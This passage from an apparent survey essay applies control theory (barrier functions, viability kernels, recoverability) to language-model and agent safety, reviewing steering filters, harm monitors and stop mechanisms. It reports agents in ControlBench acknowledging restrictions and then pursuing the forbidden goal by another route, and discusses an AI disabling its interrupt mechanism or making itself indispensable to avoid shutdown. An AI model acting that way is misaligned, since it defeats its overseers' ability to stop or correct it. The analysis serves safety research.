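This system is not fully controllable, because no input can shorten the text. But to keep the text in K, a controller only needs one next token at each step that keeps the text in K and leaves it possible to stay there. If the model may end its answer at any point, every text in K is viable, since a finished text no longer changes.

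Text is hard to calculate with because it has no fixed length and no obvious measure of distance. Many researchers therefore use the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally to predict the next token. Each token's list has a fixed length, and a controller can shift it slightly in any direction.

Researchers usually define K by training a classifier, a second model that learns from labelled examples to score texts or activations. K is the set of states whose score falls on the safe side of a threshold.

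### Blocking tokens by their score

In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) apply the discrete-time barrier condition to the text itself. Their experiment aimed to make Llama 3 8B write only positive-sounding text. A sentiment classifier gave each text positive, neutral and negative scores that add up to 1. They defined h as the positive score minus the larger of the other two, so text is acceptable if h is at least zero. The filter allows a token if h after adding it is at least 1 − α times its previous value, where α is between 0 and 1.

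Suppose the text so far scores 0.7 for positive, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for negative, so that h = 0.5. With α = 0.3, the next token must keep h at or above 0.35. With α = 0.8, h may fall as low as 0.1. With α = 1, the filter blocks only tokens that would make h negative.

The filter tests tokens in order of probability until a set number have passed. It gives all other tokens a probability of zero, and the model picks from those that passed in proportion to their original probabilities. Miyaoka and Inoue compared α = 0.3 and α = 0.8 with α = 1, which they call a blacklist, and with no filter. They report that the barrier condition completed the task with fewer interventions than the blacklist. It probably needs fewer because it intervenes before the text is so close to the boundary that most continuations are unacceptable.

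The filter computes the score of the actual next text, so its guarantee does not depend on an approximate model of Llama. If h starts at zero or above and every chosen token passes, h never becomes negative. But the claim that the filter guarantees acceptable text assumes that at least one token passes at every step. If the tokens that pass have a combined probability of only 5 per cent, the model has to continue with words it would rarely choose, and the text may become unnatural. The filter also runs the classifier on every token it tests.

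Judging unfinished text can block good sentences. In an example by Miyaoka and Inoue, a sentence begins by denying that someone will be a good researcher and ends by saying that they already are one. The beginning sounds discouraging, but the whole sentence is a compliment.

This method keeps a sentiment score within limits, and a cheerful recommendation of the wrong dose of medicine would score well. A follow-up, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), again filters the predicted tokens, so the result still depends on how well the score reflects what people want.

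### Steering the computation of a single token

A controller can also intervene while the model is still computing the next token. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) study this for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers, where a mechanism called attention updates each vector with information from the others. After the last layer, the last token's vector determines the next token.

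Silvestre and colleagues treat depth in the network as time, so the trajectory runs from the first layer to the last. They approximate the separate layers as continuous motion. The state consists of all the token vectors, but the controller can move only the first token's vector. A classifier scores the last token's vector for toxicity, and h is the distance between this score and a fixed threshold.

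Moving the first vector changes the last one's speed and direction through attention, but does not immediately change its position. Silvestre and colleagues therefore apply the barrier condition twice, as in the high-order barrier function for the car.

They prove that, for any given layer and vectors and almost every choice of attention weights, the controller can change the motion of the last vector in every direction by moving the first. The function h is then a barrier function if there is always some direction in which the toxicity score changes. Influence in every direction is more than safety requires, because being able to raise h would be enough.

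However, the result does not cover a whole trajectory of a particular model, because the exceptional weights can differ from state to state. For example, a number p chosen at random between 0 and 1 almost certainly differs from any fixed x, but if x moves continuously from 0 to 1, it equals p at some point. Similarly, a language model's trajectory may pass through a state in which the first token has too little influence. The theorem also assumes that the controller can move the first vector as fast as necessary. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* does not cover how to design the controller.

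The guarantee must be established again for every token. After the model adds a token, the new last vector passes through all the layers and must also start in an acceptable state, which staying within limits during the previous pass does not ensure.

### Keeping a margin from the threshold

An ordinary barrier function allows the toxicity score to come arbitrarily close to its threshold, so a small error can push it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a margin ε to the same continuous model. They use the function

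V = ln(h / (h − ε))

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. The controller must satisfy

V' ≤ −β(V − V(h_c))

where h_c is a target distance from the threshold and β sets the speed of the correction. If h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, h must rise at a rate of about 0.115 when it is at 0.2. An ordinary barrier function would still allow it to fall there. Singh and colleagues prove that h never drops below its starting value or h_c, whichever is smaller, as long as the trajectory stays in a region where the controller has enough influence.

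They tested the method on a simulated transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. They compared it with the ordinary barrier function in 150 trials without disturbances and in 40 trials for each strength of an adversarial disturbance:

| Measure | Ordinary barrier function | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest distance to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Crossed the threshold, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
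| Crossed the threshold, disturbance up to 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance up to 0.2 | 78% | 65% |
| Average control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The margin helped, but it took 56 times as much control effort. The simulation produced no text, so it can't show how such strong interventions would affect a model's writing. In 1.3 per cent of the undisturbed trials, h fell below the margin of 0.1 despite the theorem. Singh and colleagues think a plausible cause is that the simulated controller acts only at intervals, whereas the theorem assumes continuous control.

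Singh and colleagues also show how a guarantee can carry over from one score to another. Their method needs a smooth classifier, and many real classifiers are not smooth. If a smooth substitute differs from the real classifier by at most 0.03 everywhere and the controller keeps a margin of 0.1 on the substitute, the real score keeps a margin of at least 0.07. Nobody has a similar bound between the score and actual harm, which would make the guarantee much more valuable. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

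### Predicting where a response is heading

A model can be on course for a harmful response while its text is still harmless. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, try to detect this early. Their method, BRT-Align, treats the layer 20 activations for the latest token as the state z and each new token as a step. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability that a text is offensive, and the text counts as a failure if that probability is at least 50 per cent.

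Karnik and Bansal train a neural network to estimate V(z), the smallest margin to failure between now and the end of the response. A value of zero or less predicts failure, and the system can then stop the model or alert a person. It can also steer the model by searching for a small shift of z that maximizes V, but it leaves z unchanged if V is above a chosen threshold.

They tested BRT-Align on five open models, with names that indicate between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. The training prompts came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and the test prompts from BeaverTails and two other collections. One version of V learns by working backwards from token to token, and a simpler version gives every token of a response the score of the finished response. The comparison methods were SaP, which encloses acceptable activations in a region with flat sides, and Re-Control, which also steers with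 a learned value function. For Llama 2 7B, the monitors performed as follows:

| Method | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | 100% | 0.5% |
| Re-Control | 0% | 100% |
| BRT-Align, working backwards | 98.5% | 75% |
| BRT-Align, final score only | 96% | 84% |

SaP flagged almost everything and Re-Control flagged nothing, so neither is a demanding baseline on this model. Most of BRT-Align's alarms would be false if 5 per cent of responses were unsafe and these rates still applied. About 17 per cent of the backward-working version's alarms would be correct, and 24 per cent of the simpler version's.

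Karnik and Bansal report that steering substantially reduced unsafe responses while preserving coherence and diversity. They measured coherence by how similar the activations for the prompt and the response were, and diversity by how rarely the response repeated sequences of words. Neither measure shows whether the response was correct or useful. They judged the safety of steered responses with the same classifier that had defined failure, so the result shows only that fewer responses failed that classifier, which could still pass politely worded dangerous instructions.

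A negative V(z) means that the model is heading for failure if nobody steers it, but the failure may still be avoidable. BRT-Align can therefore flag states that are in the viability kernel, and those are the flagged states where steering is useful.

Also, z is not a complete state. Karnik and Bansal simplify the dynamics by assuming that the model always chooses its most probable token and that each z determines the next. But a real transformer also uses stored information about all earlier tokens, so two texts could have the same z and continue differently, one harmlessly and the other not, and no function of z alone could distinguish them.

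### Learned barriers for activations

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also treats activations as the state but learns the barrier functions from data. Its method, BarrierSteer, collects the activations for every token of responses that people or classifiers have labelled safe or unsafe. It then trains neural networks to output only positive values for a safe activation and at least one negative value for an unsafe one.

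Every token in an unsafe response is labeled "unsafe". If a 200-token response becomes harmful at token 150, the 149 harmless tokens before it get the same label. The labels therefore describe K inaccurately, but they may help the networks recognize early signs of harm, much as the viability kernel excludes states that have not yet failed.

If the activations h_t for the latest token violate a learned constraint, BarrierSteer replaces them with ones that are closer to the safe region. It treats the change from the previous token's activations as an input u that it can choose freely:

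h' = u

BarrierSteer models a language model's activations as the simplest controllable system. When inputs are unlimited, almost any smooth function can serve as a barrier for such a system. It is harder to ensure that the learned function reflects harm and that real activations behave as BarrierSteer assumes near the current state. BarrierSteer does not predict the rest of the response. After each correction, the language model computes the next token's activations as usual, and BarrierSteer may have to correct them again.

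A larger α made the safety filters discussed earlier intervene later, but it makes BarrierSteer steer more strongly. BarrierSteer acts only when a constraint is already violated, and outside the safe set a larger α requires a faster return to it.

People may want several constraints at once, such as avoiding harm and protecting privacy. For two barrier values b₁ and b₂, BarrierSteer combines them into

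B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂))

which is always slightly less than the smaller of the two. With κ = 10, b₁ = 0.2 and b₂ = 0.5, B is about 0.195. If B is at least zero, both constraints hold. This formula lets BarrierSteer calculate the correction directly, without a search. Tran and colleagues report that steering is 58 to 79 times faster than with SaP.

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four model families against ten types of attack meant to elicit harmful answers. They report that it greatly reduced the attacks' success rates while preserving performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. These two tests are better evidence of usefulness than measures of repetition. The reduction in attack success is an average over the attacks tried, and they state that their theoretical guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the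 intended safety property.

### From activations to the real world

The methods keep different quantities within limits, and their guarantees rest on different assumptions:

| Study | Quantity kept within limits | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Miyaoka and Inoue | Sentiment score of the text | Some token always passes the filter |
| Silvestre and colleagues | Toxicity score of the last token's vector | The first token can always influence it enough |
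| Singh and colleagues | The same score, with a margin | The same, and a suitable starting state |
| Karnik and Bansal | Predicted offensiveness of the response | The learned value function is accurate |
| Tran and colleagues | Learned functions of the activations | They reflect harm, and the local model is accurate |

None of these quantities is an effect on the world, so a guarantee about activations protects people only if it carries over to what the system does.

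Lutkus and colleagues give conditions under which this works. They study systems in general, not language models, and their examples are a pole balanced on a cart and two vehicles avoiding a collision. An encoder compresses the real state x into a shorter code z, and the designer proves safety for a model of how z changes. The proof carries over to the real system under two conditions:

- No unsafe real state has the same code as a state counted as safe.
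- The model of z is accurate enough everywhere in the relevant region.

The two heated rooms show why the codes matter. Suppose K requires both rooms to be between 18 and 24 degrees, and the code is their average temperature. An average of 21 could mean that both rooms are at 21, or that one is at 15 and the other at 27. No average guarantees safety by itself. But if the designer knows the rooms differ by at most 4 degrees, every average between 20 and 22 guarantees that both are in range.

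Accuracy determines how much margin the designer needs. Let γ be the largest error of the model in predicting how z changes, L the most that the barrier function h can change per unit of change in z, and α the rate in the barrier condition. Lutkus and colleagues prove that the real system stays in the set where

h ≥ −Lγ/α

provided that all codes in this larger set are still safe. With L = 2, γ = 0.01 and α = 0.5, h can fall to −0.04. If the error is ten times larger, h can fall to −0.4, and the larger set may include unsafe codes.

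Both conditions are hard to meet with language models. The text "take two tablets" may be right for one patient and dangerous for another, but a classifier that sees only the text gives it the same score in both cases. To guarantee safety for every patient, the designer would have to count the text as unsafe or include information about the patient in the state. The guarantee also requires a bound on the classifier's worst-case error. A monitor that catches 98.5 per cent of unsafe test responses may be useful, but this average doesn't limit the error on the next prompt.

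### Agents that act

AI agents make purchases, run programs and move money, so the acceptable region has to be defined over the results of their actions as well as the text they write.

Marín and Chaudhary define an agent's state by statistics of its behavior. Their Agent Viability Framework limits how far the agent's transactions and tool calls can drift from their usual pattern, how differently it can treat different groups of people, and how high a measure of instability can rise.

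Marín and Chaudhary prove that the framework's viability kernel is never empty, because the supervising program always has at least one permitted action: stopping the agent, which counts as a controlled exit. The proof does not show that the agent can keep working within its limits. They treat that stronger claim as a hypothesis, which requires the program to tighten its thresholds fast enough to offset the agent's drift.

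The framework also estimates when the agent will leave the acceptable region. It combines the distances to the three limits into an index with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and extrapolates its recent trend to zero. The index can stay positive after the agent has broken a limit. For example, if the first distance is −0.1 and the others are 0.9, the index is 0.4. If the index is falling by 0.01 per evaluation, the predicted exit is 40 evaluations away, although the agent has already broken the first limit. Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative, but it is an upper limit on the remaining time, so the warning can come too late. They also check each limit separately, which would detect this violation.

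One of the paper's examples shows why checking single actions is not enough. A transfer of 4,800 dollars may be normal, but five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to avoid a reporting threshold. The index stays in its safe range throughout, and a separate check of the sequence blocks the last transfer. The paper supports the framework with worked examples and leaves quantitative tests for later, so the framework's error rates are unknown.

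*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines failure by outcomes. For a shopping agent, failure could mean that the user's bank balance falls below the monthly cost of living, and for a driving agent, it could mean a collision. The agent sees only a textual description of the world, so the system works with a code based on the agent's recent observations and actions. Pandya and colleagues note that one code can correspond to several real states, all of which must then lie outside the failure set. Lutkus and colleagues place the same requirement on safe codes.

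One safety filter has two parts. A monitor estimates whether a proposed action still leaves a way to avoid failure, and if it doesn't, a fallback policy replaces the action with a safer one. Most existing filters for language models only refuse, but a driving agent that refuses to steer may hit an obstacle. Both parts learn from simulated outcomes, and the same filter can protect different language models without access to their internals.

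Pandya and colleagues tested the filter in three simulated settings: driving a car, online shopping and advising a human driver. They report that monitors trained on outcomes were more accurate than existing ones based on text labels, without any loss in task performance. Replacing dangerous actions also gave a better balance of safety and performance than blocking them. In the third setting, the human controls the car, so the driver's reactions to the advice are part of the system's dynamics. The filter may therefore fail with drivers who react differently from the simulated one.

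The exact solution of their equations would give the viability kernel. The trained filter only approximates it, and its training discounts the future. Suppose the margin to failure is 1 at every step until an unavoidable crash, when it becomes −1. With a discount factor of γ per step, the value n steps before the crash is

1 − 2γⁿ

For γ = 0.99, this value is negative only within the last 68 steps, so even a perfectly trained monitor would classify earlier states as safe. A γ closer to 1 gives earlier warnings. At γ = 0.999, the value is negative for the last 692 steps.

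This work comes closest to real-world safety because it measures harms directly, such as a collision or an empty bank account, rather than through a proxy score. But the evidence comes from simulators, where the agent's exact distance to failure is known. A bank balance is still easy to measure outside a simulator. But if an agent gives medical advice or influences what people believe, the filter may detect the harm late or never, and the designer has no comparable measure of distance to failure to train the filter on.

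## Whether staying in an acceptable region is enough

The reply to the impossibility arguments depends on defining safety as staying in the acceptable region K, and critics can reject that definition. The constraints that define K may omit an important harm. A system that does nothing may stay in K, and so may a world in which people are unharmed but have no say over what happens.

### Describing the right region

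Suppose the heater in the room burns gas and gives off carbon monoxide, but K covers only the temperature. A limiter that keeps the room between 18 and 24 degrees then has a valid safety proof even while the carbon monoxide poisons everyone inside. K is the wrong region because it includes states with lethal levels of carbon monoxide.

Accounting for the missing harm in K can change whether K is viable. Suppose the only remedy is to keep a window open, which makes the room lose heat twice as fast, at 0.4 degrees per hour for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. If it is 5 degrees outdoors, even full heating can't hold the room above 17.5 degrees, so the viability kernel is empty, although the old K was viable. Each further condition removes states from K and can only shrink the kernel, so a designer who overlooks a harm may consider too many states safe.

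Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between technical failure, in which an AI does not work the way its builders think, and philosophical failure, in which they build the wrong thing. A safety proof can prevent technical failure but not philosophical failure, because people have to choose the acceptable region K before the proof begins.

People may also disagree about K, or one person may want incompatible things. Brcic and Yampolskiy give the example of sport, in which people suffer in the short term to do better later. If K required constant comfort, it would rule out training.

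Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalize or compare. Perrier also proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from hardware through training and model outputs to society, each with its own states, measurements and possible interventions. Separating these layers helps in specifying the acceptable region, K, because a limit on one layer may not protect people at another. For example, a cap on a toxicity score restricts a model's outputs but not what people do with them.

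In Perrier's worked example, one controller adjusts a model's weights during training, and another corrects its outputs to keep a score such as toxicity close to a target. Both minimize an average cost, which is a weaker goal than staying in K. Suppose only the first controller is used, and the model has a single weight whose deviation the controller halves at each step. Each step also adds noise to the weight, and the score equals the weight plus separate noise, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The score then exceeds its target by more than 0.5 about once in 1,900 steps. Perrier considers high-probability bounds more practical for language models than absolute guarantees.

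One objection is Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Perrier replies that this affects every method that optimizes an objective, and that robust control and game theory can allow for attempts to exploit the objective. But robust methods only cover the kinds of error that the designer has included in the model, so allowing for any outdoor temperature would not have revealed the carbon monoxide.

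Another objection is that language models are too large and complicated for control theory. Perrier replies that even approximate models can provide safety bounds. Those bounds are guaranteed to hold only if the approximation error is also bounded.

### Usefulness as part of the region

If K only excludes harms, switching a system off will often keep it in K. The Agent Viability Framework relies on this by including stopping the agent among the permitted actions.

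Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by building a minimum level of usefulness into K. The heated room example already does this, because K excludes temperatures below 18 degrees. Designers can also include deadlines if time is one of the state variables. Suppose a robot has to deliver medicine by noon. Before noon, K contains all harmless states, but from noon onwards it contains only those in which the medicine has arrived. A robot that stays switched off leaves K at noon. If it is 3 kilometres from the patient and can move at up to 6 km/h, it leaves the viability kernel at 11:30.

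Staying in the acceptable region K is not enough for a task without a deadline. If a robot only has to deliver medicine eventually, it can wait indefinitely without failing at any particular moment. The designer therefore has to require that the robot reach a target as well as stay in K.

### Recoverability

According to *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026), a reach-avoid set contains the states from which a system can reach a target region while avoiding an unsafe one. If the target is a safe stop, or another condition people want to be able to return to, these are the states from which the system can recover.

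A controller may be able to keep a system safe without being able to bring it back. Take x' = x + u with u between −1 and 1, let K run from −2 to 2, and let the target be 0. At x = 1, the input −1 holds the state where it is, and every other input makes it rise. The state can therefore stay at 1 forever but can never return to 0. From x = 0.9, the same input gives

x(t) = 1 − 0.1e^t

which reaches 0 after ln 10, or about 2.3 time units. The controller can then hold it there with u = 0.

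| Starting state | Can the controller keep it in K? | Shortest time to reach 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 4.6 |
| 1 | Yes | Never |
| 1.1 | No | Never |

In this system, −1 and 1 are the only viable states from which it can't return to 0. But if it must return within one time unit, it has to start between −0.63 and 0.63. In other systems, the difference between staying viable and being able to recover is larger. For example, a satellite that runs out of fuel in a high orbit may stay there for centuries, but its operators can't bring it back.

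If a system can stay at its target, its recoverable states are viable, so engineers can start from a small region they know to be viable and find a larger one around it.

Recoverability can also reduce how much engineers have to prove. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify only a trusted recovery mode. The controller that normally runs the robot may be a learned policy that nobody can verify. In advance, they compute a tube, a region around a reference trajectory from which the recovery mode can bring the robot back. If the robot switches to this mode at time τ while inside the tube, its distance d from the reference obeys

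d(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ))d(τ)

for some positive rate γ. Here d is a distance adapted to the robot's dynamics.

For x' = x + u, the recovery mode could be u = −2x, which gives x' = −x and returns the state towards 0. This rule stays within the input limits only for x between −0.5 and 0.5, so that range can serve as the tube. Inside it, the unverified controller may use any input. If x starts at 0 and the controller holds u at 1, x leaves the tube after 0.41 time units, so a monitor has to switch to the recovery mode before then.

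Berrueta and colleagues report that their method repeatedly recovered a full-size autonomous racing car from aggressive driving in the rain. The same idea could let people use an AI they can't verify, provided that a verified fallback can take over in time. But the theorem applies only once the recovery mode has control. Unlike a car's driving policy, an AI agent with access to the monitor might try to prevent the switch to recovery mode.

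It can also be unclear what recovery means for a software agent. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, point out that a saved state may be a bad place to resume because it can contain outdated or unverified work. In their tests with files, a system could restore its data accurately and complete the task despite resuming from a starting point that the rules did not allow. Restoring an agent's files also does not undo effects outside the saved state, such as an email the agent has sent.

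### The power to stop and override

Viability and recoverability require suitable inputs to exist, but people need not be the ones who choose them. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety requires "effective controllability", meaning that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain a running AI system, and that the system remains useful when they don't intervene. Control signals must take priority over the system's task, stop it in time, be binding, and stay in force throughout long tasks. The system must also record control decisions so that people can inspect them.

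This demand is weaker than Kalman's property. A person in charge of the two heated rooms can interrupt the system by closing the shared valve, override it by taking the valve over from the thermostat, redirect it by changing the target average from 21 to 20 degrees, or constrain it by capping the heat. But no valve setting will bring one room to 22 degrees and the other to 18, so the system still lacks Kalman's property.

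Controllability in this sense requires more than viability, because an AI could satisfy viability by keeping the world in K while ignoring every command.

To test current agents, Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a set of 900 high-risk tasks in six categories. Each task combines an objective with a restriction or stop condition, and the agent fails if it makes material progress towards the forbidden behavior. The agents used GPT-5.2 and OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a model use tools. One of the categories is internal reconnaissance, which means gathering information about an organization's systems. The failure rates were:

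| Agent | All tasks | Internal reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw alone | 63% | 93% |
| With publicly available safety skills | 58% | 90% |
| With automatically selected skills | 59% | 91% |

Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the same goal by another route. This is evidence that they do not reliably respect restrictions, but not that people couldn't stop them. The restrictions were part of the task text, and an operator can shut down an agent's computer without the agent's cooperation. The tasks also came from adversarial prompts, so 63 per cent does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. OpenClaw had 900 seconds per session and up to eight retries, while the other two agents had 600 seconds and five retries, which may explain part of the small difference between the agents.

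Li and colleagues answer three objections:

- **Better alignment will make separate control unnecessary.** They reply that alignment shapes what a system usually does, while control is needed when its usual behavior is unsafe or disputed.
- **Existing guardrails already provide control.** They reply that guardrails mostly check single prompts or actions, so an agent can look for another route after one has been blocked.
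- **Control makes AI less useful.** They accept that it can cause needless refusals and interruptions, but consider this a price worth paying where an AI's actions could do irreversible damage.

The reply about alignment is convincing, since even a careful driver needs brakes. But a sufficiently capable AI trying to avoid interruption might disable the mechanism, so the AI must either accept interruption or be unable to prevent it. Li and colleagues present their control architecture as a design goal and do not claim to have built it.

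### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping an AI is safe only if the world stays in the acceptable region K afterwards. A pilot can't make an aircraft safe by switching everything off in mid-air, because the aircraft still has to land.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* that cutting a humanoid robot's power makes it fall over. Their emergency stop instead starts a fallback controller that brings the robot into a stable standing posture. They count a state as stoppable if the controller has at least a chosen probability of reaching that posture without a fall or forbidden collision. The set of stoppable states therefore depends on the fallback controller, and a better controller could enlarge it.

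Sun and colleagues simulated emergency stops from states recorded on a real robot and trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed. The network can trigger a stop when the predicted chance of success falls below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 90 per cent, at least about one in ten of these stops will fail even if the predictions are accurate. A higher threshold makes the stops safer but interrupts the robot's work more often.

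When other people depend on a service, stopping it can harm them too. If it is 5 degrees outdoors, a room at 21 degrees cools to 18 in about one hour after its heating stops. If the backup heater takes two hours to start, the operator can't safely stop the main heater without warning. Insulation that halves the heat loss would give the operator just over two hours. Designers can therefore make a system safer to stop by preparing a backup and by making conditions worsen more slowly after it stops.

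According to *Human Control* (2023), an agent that obeys every request to shut down can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If switching it off would cause serious harm, even a vigilant person may have no reason to ask. Yampolskiy quotes a similar warning from Kaczynski's anti-technology manifesto, that people might become so dependent on machines that "turning them off would amount to suicide". The off switch would still work, but using it would take the world out of the acceptable region K. Organizations could look for such dependence by regularly running a service without its AI while a backup is ready.

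### Protected but powerless

Yampolskiy claims that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". His argument compares different ways of dividing decisions between people and a superintelligence:

1. If people are in control, they can give harmful or contradictory orders, so they are not safe.
2. If the AI decides what is best for them, they are not in control.
3. Arrangements in between trade safety against control and guarantee neither.

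Yampolskiy adds that people would not be safe under an AI that decides for them either. Yudkowsky has proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy argues that these improved people would have different values, so the AI would have to replace present people or impose those values on them. He also argues that an advisor with the same values as people would not be very useful. But a doctor who shares a patient's wish to recover can still be useful, because the doctor knows more about medicine.

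The conclusion depends on the third step, for which Yampolskiy gives a schematic graph but no proof. The heated room is a counterexample to the general claim. Its limiter protects the occupants from heat and cold by keeping the temperature between 18 and 24 degrees, and they can still choose any temperature in that range. Yampolskiy is right if respecting people means giving them complete control, because anyone who can steer a system into every state can also steer it out of K. But in *The Uncontrollability of AI*, Yampolskiy himself calls an equilibrium between human control and AI autonomy the best chance to protect humanity.

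The occupants' choice is less secure if someone else controls the limiter. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without regard to their interests, even if it never does. Sparrow compares people under a benevolent superintelligence to the pets of kind owners. They might live well, but only as long as the superintelligence allowed it.

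Some people hold instead that a person is free as long as nobody actually interferes. By that standard, people could be free under a benevolent AI. They would still have a practical reason to worry, because the AI might stop being benevolent.

In terms of viability theory, Sparrow's standard requires limits on the AI that leave people a robust kernel even if it turns against them. He doubts that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and sees this as a strong reason to stop research that might lead to one.

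People can address Sparrow's objection while still defining safety as staying in K if they accept only states from which they could stop or replace the AI. A world in which they were unharmed but powerless would then count as a failure. But K would become harder to describe and check, because whether a state is acceptable would depend on what people could still do from there. People would also need a way to contest the limits of K. On Pettit's account, laws are compatible with freedom only if citizens can effectively challenge them.

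### When the person steering chooses badly

Giving people more power over an AI can make it more dangerous, because some of them may use it to cause harm. Yampolskiy presents this as a dilemma. If malicious people can't control the AI, everyone else loses control too, and if they can, the AI is unsafe.

But different people can have different powers. Any passenger on a train can pull the emergency brake, but only the driver can drive. On many railways, the driver can also delay the emergency brake so that a burning train does not stop in a tunnel.

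Being able to stop a system is often less dangerous than being able to steer it, because designers can prepare for the state that stopping leads to. If x' = x + u starts at 0, someone who can choose any input between −1 and 1 can drive it out of K after 1.1 time units by holding u at 1. Someone who can only switch on the recovery mode u = −2x can't do this, because that mode always moves the state towards 0 when it starts inside the tube. But an attacker may want to stop a hospital's power supply, so its designers have to restrict who can stop it as well as who can steer it.
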